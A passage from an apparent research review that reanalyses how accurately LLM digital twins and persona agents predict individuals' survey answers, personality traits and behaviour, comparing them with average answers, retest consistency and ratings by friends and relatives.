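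One result does suggest that digital twins capture information about particular people. In a study on emotions, participants and their twins each wrote about feeling grateful or lacking control. Peng and colleagues found that people's texts resembled their own twin's more than a randomly chosen twin's. The twins therefore passed a mismatched-person check, though the comparison was with randomly chosen people rather than people with the same background.

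## Reanalyses that subtract the average answer

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, a model with a person's full record was barely more accurate than one with no information about the person. Most of its accuracy must therefore come from predicting how people in general answer. Ahn and colleagues measured how much accuracy remains after subtracting the average answer. They mostly rescored predictions that other teams had released rather than building new agents.

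### Four datasets on one scale

Two of their four datasets, the 19 studies and the original Twin-2K-500 predictions, appeared in the previous section. The third contains GPT-3's predictions for respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies, a political survey. The fourth, SocSci210, contains 210 social science experiments. Its creators fine-tuned an open model, Socrates, on 170 of the experiments, and Ahn and colleagues ran it on the other 40.

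The reanalyses first convert every answer and prediction to a scale from 0 to 100. They then subtract each item's mean human answer from both, pool the resulting pairs, and square the correlation. The result is the share of the variation around item means that the predictions can account for.

Suppose people's support for one policy averages 70 and for another 40. Ines answers 90 and 30, and her agent predicts 75 and 45. The raw answers look like a fair match because Ines and her agent both rate the first policy much higher. Subtracting the averages leaves deviations of +20 and −10 for Ines, but +5 and +5 for the agent. The agent's predictions don't capture that she supports the first policy more than average and the second less.

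The conversion to a common scale matters because deviations on a 0-to-100 slider are much larger than on a five-point scale, so the sliders would otherwise dominate the pooled correlation. In Twin-2K-500, the predictions account for 14.3% of the variation on the 16 five-point questions and only 0.9% on the ten sliders. Without the conversion, the overall result would have been 0.9% instead of 5.3%.

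The table shows the main results, with accuracy on a scale where 100 means exact agreement. The accuracy figures for Twin-2K-500 and SocSci210 cover a wider set of questions than the figures in the preceding column.

| Predictions | Questions | People | Variation around item means explained | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 133 | 1,728 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
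| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 2,057 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 4 | 4,256 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 556 | 55,751 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The four percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.21, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.14. The first is close to the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues calculated by a different method, averaging across-person correlations. The election survey has the highest percentage largely because two of its four questions ask about party identification and ideology. The percentages for those two questions are 19% and 21%, compared with 0.05% for patriotism.

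### Why the average answer is more accurate

In all four datasets, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

One reason is that the model gets the averages wrong. Across the 133 questions from the 19 studies, its mean answers correlate at 0.77 with the human means but differ from them by 8.6 points on average.

The other reason is that the predictions vary more than Cronbach's rule allows. For a typical question, they have 63% of the human spread. After each item's mean is subtracted from the predictions and from the human answers, the two sets of deviations correlate at about 0.24, so the predictions should have only 24% of the human spread. Even with perfect item means, the model's squared error would be about 9% larger than that of the average answer (1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.24 × 0.63 = 1.09). Shrinking the model's deviations to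 24% of the human spread would make its error about 6% smaller than the average answer's.

Such a correction needs human answers to estimate the item means and the right amount of shrinkage. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tested similar corrections and found that small samples of human answers often did not make estimates reliably more precise.

The average answer also does better than the twins on profile correlations, which are calculated across questions for each person. Among the 1,567 participants in the 19 studies who answered at least ten of the questions, a person's answers correlated on average at 0.35 with their twin's predictions and at 0.42 with everyone else's average answers.

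### Giving each person someone else's predictions

A result as small as 4.4% could be due to chance. To check, Ahn and colleagues shuffled the model's predictions among participants in the same study 10,000 times, leaving each participant's answers in place. The share of variation explained fell from 4.44% to an average of 0.002%, and no shuffle produced more than 0.036%. The model's predictions therefore contain a small amount of information about individual participants.

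The different question versions described in the previous section cannot explain much of the 4.44%, because the same model with no personal information reached only 0.10%, or 0.60% with more randomness in its answers.

The check also doesn't show how much of the signal is specific to each individual. A model given only demographic facts reached 2.19%, about half of the full result. These facts include political party and ideology, so some of the signal may distinguish Democrats from Republicans but not one Democrat from another.

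### How much of an answer is stable

No agent can predict the part of an answer that changes from one occasion to the next. If most deviations from the item mean came from such changes, 5% might be close to the best possible result. Ahn and colleagues could test this in Twin-2K-500, because participants had answered the 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. The model had not seen the earlier answers to these questions.

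They split each answer into

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific leaning + noise.

The general tendency is how high a person answers on average across all the questions. The question-specific leaning is the part of their answer to a particular question that differs from that tendency and recurs when the question is asked again. Noise is the part that does not recur. If Karim generally answers 5 points higher than the average person but supports one policy 25 points more than the average person on both occasions, then 20 of those points are specific to that policy.

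The size of each part comes from a statistical model of all the repeated answers. The total stable share, 0.612, equals the correlation between people's first and second deviations from the item means.

| Part of the variation around item means | Share | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific leaning | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
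| Noise | 38.8% | | |

More than half of the variation is therefore stable, and the model fails to predict most of it. People's answers are consistent enough for a better predictor to improve on the model.

The earlier answer recovers only 58% of the question-specific part because it is also noisy. A single answer contains 54.8 parts question-specific leaning and about 37.5 parts noise, so it should recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) = 59%. Averaging several earlier answers would recover more.

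The model's 10% is a share of variance, which makes it look worse than the figures in earlier sections. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 with the stable leaning. Stability over four weeks is also a fairly weak requirement, since a worry that lasts two months would meet it, as would an answer that people repeated because they remembered it.

The estimate for the 19 studies is less certain because participants answered each question only once. Ahn and colleagues assume that the stable share is also 61.2% in these studies, and conclude that the model recovers 9% of the question-specific part. If people's answers to these newer questions were much less stable, with a retest correlation of 0.30, the same predictions would recover 26% of that part.

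### Which questions the model can predict

The overall figure was 10%, but it varied widely between kinds of question. Ten of the 49 questions asked whether participants supported particular policies. On these, the question-specific leanings that the model recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variation around item means. On another ten, which asked participants to estimate how many members of the public supported each policy, the figure was 1.5%. On the remaining 29, most of which came from experiments that showed different versions to different people, it was 0.4%.

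The differences in stability are much smaller. Question-specific leanings made up 56% of the variation in people's own policy opinions and 50% in their answers to the other 29 questions. People answered both kinds of question consistently, but the model could usefully predict only the policy opinions. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06, which also fits the median correlation of 0.028 that *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* found for experiments with the same participants.

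The obvious explanation is that a record containing someone's party and ideology helps a lot in predicting their view of a policy and little in predicting how they react to a probability puzzle. The model might also be overlooking relevant information in the record. The difference between question sets is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, to the same records. For each question, it learned from some participants' answers and then predicted the answers of people it had not seen. It accounted for 9.0% of the variation in the 19 studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the language model's 4.4% and 5.3%. The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information as the language model extracted. Like XGBoost in the previous section,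 the regression had the advantage of learning from real answers to each question. It still left about three quarters of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500 unexplained, so the records probably lack much of the information needed to predict people's answers.

### More information, other models and fine-tuning

The most common response to weak results is to give the model more information about each person. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's results did improve as its information grew:

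| What the model received | Variation around item means explained | Recovery of question-specific leanings, as a share of that variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Demographic facts | 2.19% | 3.11% |
| A summary of the person's psychological profile | 2.50% | 2.46% |
| The full record | 4.44% | 4.31% |

The second column can exceed the first because Ahn and colleagues estimate recovery separately, using a method that ignores errors in the item means. The summary of the person's psychology predicted question-specific leanings no better than demographic facts did. It did help the model predict who gives high answers in general, which accounts for much less of the variation.

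How researchers organise the record may matter too. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote each person's Twin-2K-500 record as a profile covering their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate options. For 100 respondents, this raised the accuracy of two small GPT-5.4 models by 1.27 and 1.19 points over the raw record. Both gains are less than half of the 2.9 points by which GPT-4.1 mini trailed the average answer on the same tasks. A gain in accuracy could also come from better item means, so researchers would need correlations between deviations to tell whether the new profiles capture individuals better.

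As Peng and colleagues had found, changing the model made little difference. At their default randomness settings, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models each accounted for 2.2% to 3.4% of the variation in the 19 studies. GPT-4.1 accounted for 3.1% at its default setting and 4.4% with no randomness.

Fine-tuning on human answers made individual predictions worse. Recovery of question-specific leanings fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation in the 19 studies and from 5.7% to 0.5% in Twin-2K-500. In the 19 studies, the spread of the predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Most of the added variety did not match the right people, so measuring spread alone would have made the fine-tuned model look clearly better. The item means also became less accurate, and their average error rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points in the 19 studies.

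These are only two attempts at fine-tuning, and Peng and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, so a better procedure might avoid the damage. The experiments in SocSci210 suggest another difficulty. One version of Socrates accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the studies it was trained on but only 0.7% in new studies. A second version, trained by a different method, accounted for 3.7% in its training studies and 1.8% in new ones. GPT-4o mini, without this training, also reached 1.8% in the new studies, so the training gave Socrates no advantage there.

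### The trouble with dividing by retest accuracy

Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins reached about 88% of the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation, the model reached 89.0%, but predicting the average answer for every participant did better, at 92.6%.

The ratio is so easy to score well on because people's own consistency is a lower standard than it seems. Both of a person's answers contain noise, so the difference between them includes the noise from both. The item mean contains almost none because it averages over many people.

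The Twin-2K-500 figures show how much this matters. Around each item mean, answers have a standard deviation of about 26 points. If they are normally distributed, guessing the mean misses by 0.80 × 26 = 20.8 points on average, for an accuracy of 79.2. With a retest correlation of 0.612, the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of

26 × √(2 × (1 − 0.612)) = 22.9,

so the average difference is 18.3 points and the retest accuracy is 81.7. Dividing 79.2 by 81.7 gives 97%, for an agent with no information about anyone. The actual evaluation gives the average answer 92.6%, probably in part because it includes yes-or-no questions that it scores as simply right or wrong.

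If the retest correlation were below 0.50, the average answer would be closer to a person's second answer than their own first answer was, and the ratio would exceed 100%. Noisier questions therefore make it easier for an uninformed agent to appear as accurate as a human retest.

A more informative scale would set the average answer to 0 and the retest to 1. On that scale, the twins score (72.65 − 75.56) / (81.63 − 75.56) = −0.48.

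The objection also applies to the normalized accuracy of 0.83 that Park and colleagues reported for their interview agents on the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues note that the data are not public, so outside researchers cannot calculate an average-answer baseline for the same participants.

### The typical answer for a profile

An agent can also give the typical answer for people of a given age, country and outlook. *Answering the persona, not the person* measured this using data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received each respondent's background and personal values and answered 15 attitude questions. The researchers used the human data to estimate the expected answer for each profile.

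People's actual answers correlated 0.44 with the expected answer for their profile. The models' answers correlated more strongly with it, at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched person's answers.

Those lower figures are about what the profile alone would produce. If the models' answers were related to a person's only through the expected answer, the correlations would be 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. The models' answers therefore contained almost nothing about the individual beyond the typical answer for the profile. They also reflected that typical answer imperfectly, since the expected answer itself would have reached a correlation of 0.44.

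Asking the models again did not reproduce the human variation that the profile left unexplained. The variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large, and because it was random, it could not have matched particular people.

### What carries over to personality traits

Ahn and colleagues mostly analysed questions about attitudes, choices and judgments. In Twin-2K-500, the model received the personality tests as part of the record and did not have to predict them. The study's results therefore apply to trait scores only indirectly.

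The term "question-specific" can also mislead. Extraversion is a tendency to give high answers to a certain group of questions, not to every question, so in a survey on many topics most of it would count as question-specific leaning. The finding that general tendencies make up only 6.4% of the variation is therefore no evidence that traits are weak.

Trait scores also benefit from averaging over several items, and the ten policy questions show roughly how much this could help. The published figures for these questions imply that the model's predictions correlate about 0.65 with people's general level of support and 0.41 with the rest of their deviations, including noise. If the model's answers divide between these two parts in the same proportion as people's, the correlation is about 0.46 for single questions and 0.58 for the average of all ten.

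However, averaging cannot make up for poor information. Ahn and colleagues report that, for the 91 constructs Stojanov studied, the average correlations across people ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona.

Zhang and Ma come closest to separating average answers from individual ones on a Big Five inventory. When they corrected the agents' error on each item, the differences in average trait scores largely disappeared, but the correlations across people remained weak. Adjusting the agents' answers to match the distribution of people's answers on each item consistently lowered the item-level correlations, much as fine-tuning had made the predictions more varied but less accurate about individuals. Fully separating stable leanings from noise requires people to answer the same inventory twice, as the 1,052 participants in Park and colleagues' study did.

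None of these analyses tests discriminant validity between traits. An agent that derived every answer from the person's political ideology, like the one in the previous section, could still pass the reassignment check, and subtracting item means would not expose it.

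## Checks against behaviour and other people's ratings

Most of the correlations so far compare one set of questionnaire answers with another. This is a weak test of convergent validity because the two questionnaires share a response scale, much of their wording and the person's view of themselves.

Agreement between them doesn't show whether Ines's agent would start a conversation with a stranger, or whether Ines would. Other methods remove some of what two questionnaires share, but not all of it:

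| Added method | What it removes | What may still inflate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in described situations | The rating scale and the habit of agreeing with statements | The same model answers, and the options may make the trait obvious |
| Free text | The answer options | The same model writes, and a judge has to score the text |
| Ratings by people who know the person | The model and the person's view of themselves | Raters may judge every trait by how much they like the person |

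### One persona, three methods

Zhang and colleagues used the first two of these methods alongside a questionnaire to study 75 public figures and fictional characters. Four language models played each persona. The questionnaire had 18 statements, three for each of six narrow traits, and each model answered it five times, with the statements in a different order each time. The persona then chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, where every option had a fixed score from 1 to 5. It also answered 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, and a separate model scored each answer against a written rubric.

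As an outside check, the researchers used votes from the Personality Database, a website whose users rate the personalities of well-known figures. Across the 75 personas, the questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with the votes, compared with 0.57 for the scenario choices and 0.52 for the free text. The votes cover only the Big Five, so the researchers compared assertiveness with votes on extraversion, and both intellectual curiosity and creative imagination with votes on openness. Assertiveness had the lowest correlation with the votes (0.49) and respectfulness the highest (0.71).

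The 0.62 correlation is an average over five kinds of prompt, and the results varied widely between them. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt stated the persona's traits, but those traits came from the same votes, so the comparison was circular. It was about 0.30 when the prompt left out the name and gave only the figure's quoted words or a description based on them. Without the prompts that stated the traits, the average would be roughly 0.42. Fame also helped, since a model could infer almost nothing from an ordinary person's name. In all four models, the persona's behaviour matched the votes more closely when the prompt gave only the name than when it gave encyclopedia passages without the name.

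Zhang and colleagues also built personas from 100 conversations in each of two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS. No outside ratings exist for these anonymous users. The share of tests that met all the Campbell-Fiske criteria they applied was 68% for the well-known figures, 75% for WildChat and 63% for LMSYS.

The researchers stress that these figures measure only consistency, because the same model gave all of a persona's answers. A model can portray a person consistently but inaccurately. The WildChat personas passed more often than the famous ones, although a single conversation with a chatbot usually reveals little about the user's personality.

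A simulated agent's questionnaire answers and behaviour may become more consistent with each other even as the agent becomes less like the person. When the researchers replaced the WildChat conversations with a description that another model had written from them, the average correlation between one model's questionnaire profiles and its behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.88. They note that the description may make the relevant details easier to use, or may drop individual details and leave a simpler character that is easier to play.

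A persona's consistency only weakly predicts its accuracy. Personas whose behaviour was closer to their own questionnaire answers also tended to be closer to the votes, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the two comparisons used different behavioural methods and the prompts that gave the name were left out.

### Self-descriptions that do not predict behaviour

Other researchers measured what models did in tasks, rather than asking a persona what it would do in a scenario. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the Big Five Inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire and four kinds of task. The tasks measured how many cards a model turned over in a gambling game, how strongly it linked social groups with good or bad words, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.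 About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The same study tested whether an assigned personality changes behaviour. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable. These self-ratings strongly predicted whether a prompt contained the persona (a standardised coefficient of 3.95), but how often the model gave in to the user did not (0.03), although agreeable people are expected to conform more. The effect on conformity varied somewhat between three ways of writing the persona, but it was always small compared with the effect on self-description.

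Broad traits only weakly predict single acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked models about their attitudes and intentions regarding the specific behaviour. In people, such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with later behaviour. The researchers ran 11 models many times with different settings and instructions, and correlated the models' answers with their behaviour across the runs.

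When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so runs in which a model stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to produce more stereotyped answers. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

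When the specific questions and the behaviour were tested in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between them. For giving in to the user, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. No questionnaire could have predicted this behaviour, because a model's conformity in one conversation did not correlate with its conformity in the other (−0.02). Researchers who test an agent's answers and behaviour in one conversation may therefore be measuring how well the model follows its own earlier text.

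Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the test with 30 invented characters. The characters made the models' self-descriptions more stable between conversations, but did not create a link between self-description and behaviour in any model that had lacked one.

Two other studies had similar results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models about their behaviour in situations described only in general terms, and found an average correlation of 0.04 between their direct answers and their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were asked which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-ratings with their choices in situational tests and found an inconsistent relationship, which was negative for several traits.

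Most of this evidence concerns models' own personalities. Only the experiments that assigned characters to models are directly relevant to simulated agents, and those characters came from short descriptions. An agent given a two-hour interview with a person might predict that person's behaviour from what they say they have done, even if the agent's questionnaire answers don't predict its own behaviour.

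The results do show why a match on traits cannot stand in for a match on behaviour. Take an agent whose extraversion scores correlate 0.48 with people's, as the interview agents' scores did on average across the Big Five. If extraversion correlates 0.20 with some act in both people and agents, and nothing else links the two, then the agents' acts will correlate with people's acts at only

0.20 × 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.02.

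### When another model is the judge

A judge has to score free text, and most researchers use a language model because human raters are slow and expensive. If the judge and the agent share assumptions about how a trait is expressed, some of their agreement is method variance.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras compared human and model judges. He wrote a questionnaire about tendencies that vary between language models, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave it to 25 models 30 times each. He also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated the answers, except those from their own developer, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

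The human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five traits. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but 0.18 with the human ones. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the models' self-reports of responsiveness were reasonably valid.

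The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant at p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests. Controlling for answer length and formatting left the agreement between self-reports and model judges intact, so neither explains the difference. If a single shared quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should have been at least about 0.3. But with only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

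The pattern also did not hold for verbosity, where self-reports correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.40) than with the model judges' ratings (0.20). The judges had a different bias on this trait and came close to scoring length, since their ratings correlated 0.87 with an answer's word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

Using several judge models does not solve the problem if they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues had two further models rescore the free text, and the correlations changed by only about 0.02 on average. The result therefore does not depend on which of the three models scores the text, but human raters might still score it differently. Having people rate a sample of the text, as Contreras did, would test that.

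### How well friends and relatives do

A person's self-report is also an imperfect standard, so an agent could disagree with it and still be right about the person. Ratings by people who know the person provide a second standard, and their agreement with the self-report indicates how closely an outsider can be expected to match it.

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined studies in which others rated 44,178 people. The table lists the correlations between a single rater's scores and self-ratings, uncorrected for unreliability, beside the across-person correlations of the interview agents built by Park and colleagues.

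| Trait | Strangers | Friends | Family | Interview agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The interview agents did better than a typical friend on every trait and better than a typical relative on two. Their largest advantage was on neuroticism. Connelly and Ones describe this trait as hard for others to see because it mostly concerns internal feelings, but participants could talk about it in their interviews.

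This doesn't mean the agents knew people better than their families did. The agents had the person's own account and were asked to answer as that person would. Friends and relatives gave their own opinions, and some of their disagreement with the self-report may reflect things the person fails to see. The samples and questionnaires also differed.

The benchmark varies between studies. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.49 between self-ratings and the ratings of Facebook friends. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* (Zola, Condon and Revelle, 2021) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.72 for every Big Five trait except openness, based on 921 people who opted in to an online survey. These volunteers may have chosen raters who know them unusually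 well. The benchmark also depends on whether the ratings are corrected for unreliability. In Connelly and Ones's data, correcting both sets of ratings for their instability over time raises the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.47 for friends and from 0.43 to 0.56 for relatives.

The number of raters makes a difference as well. Two friends' ratings of the same person correlate only about 0.40, so averaging several friends removes many of their individual quirks. For k friends, the expected correlation with the self-report is

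0.35 × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × 0.40),

which gives 0.49 for five friends. The interview agents therefore matched self-reports about as well as a panel of five friends would.

Statistical models can predict a person's self-ratings better than a single friend can, without using any self-description. In Youyou and colleagues' study of 86,220 people, predictions from the Facebook pages that participants had "liked" correlated 0.56 with their self-ratings. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse.

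### What a good agent should reach

An agent whose scores correlate with self-reports at about 0.13 across people does no better than a stranger. At 0.35 to 0.50, it does about as well as someone who knows the person. That is a respectable result for an agent that has to infer traits, but it is not enough for one meant to replace the person's answers, since a friend's ratings could not replace them either. A replacement should match the person's answers as well as a second set of their own answers would, which means a correlation of about 0.80 for a scale with a reliability of 0.80.

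The same benchmark can apply to discriminant evidence, since friends also let a general impression colour their ratings. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated people's mental health symptoms from short diary entries. Their ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier studies found for other people's ratings. For every group of symptoms, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with the matching self-report than with the others. The models rated people rather than simulating them, but the results show that short personal texts can support both convergent and discriminant evidence.

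A fairer human comparison for an agent would be a friend who tries to answer as the person would. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for conversation, using a game that tests whether a machine imitates someone more convincingly than that person's friends do. An earlier project, IMPersona, gave a model a person's message history and asked acquaintances whether they were chatting with a human. Both test whether an imitation is convincing, so an agent could pass by copying someone's jokes and spelling well enough and still misjudge how anxious they are.

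Matching a person's self-report is not enough if the agent is meant to show what the person is like, and not just how they would answer a survey. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Youyou and colleagues found that computer judgments of personality also predicted some life outcomes better than self-ratings did.

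Friends' ratings can help show whether an agent captures more than a person's view of themselves. Suppose an agent's scores correlate 0.48 with self-reports, and self-reports correlate 0.35 with a friend's ratings. If the agent reflects only how people see themselves, its scores should correlate about 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.17 with the friend's ratings. A clearly higher correlation, such as 0.30, would suggest that the agent also captures something that friends notice but people don't report about themselves.

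### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared agents' behaviour, trait by trait, with that of the people they simulate. Park and colleagues compared agents with participants in economic games, and Peng and colleagues compared them on many experimental outcomes. Neither grouped the behaviours by trait to check whether, for example, agents' assertive choices match people's assertive choices better than they match people's respectful ones.

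Such a study could use the existing questionnaire and 30 scenarios from Zhang and colleagues. People would answer both, and agents built from interviews with them would answer the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the self-report from the human user where possible, to remove the variance that comes from using one model throughout. Ratings by two or three friends would add a method that involves neither the model nor the person's self-image. Having people repeat the scenarios a few weeks later would show how consistent their own choices are.

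Each trait would need several behaviours, because a single act is a weak measure of a trait. If each choice correlates 0.20 with the trait and 0.10 with each of the others, the total of five choices correlates 0.38 with the trait, and the total of ten correlates 0.46.
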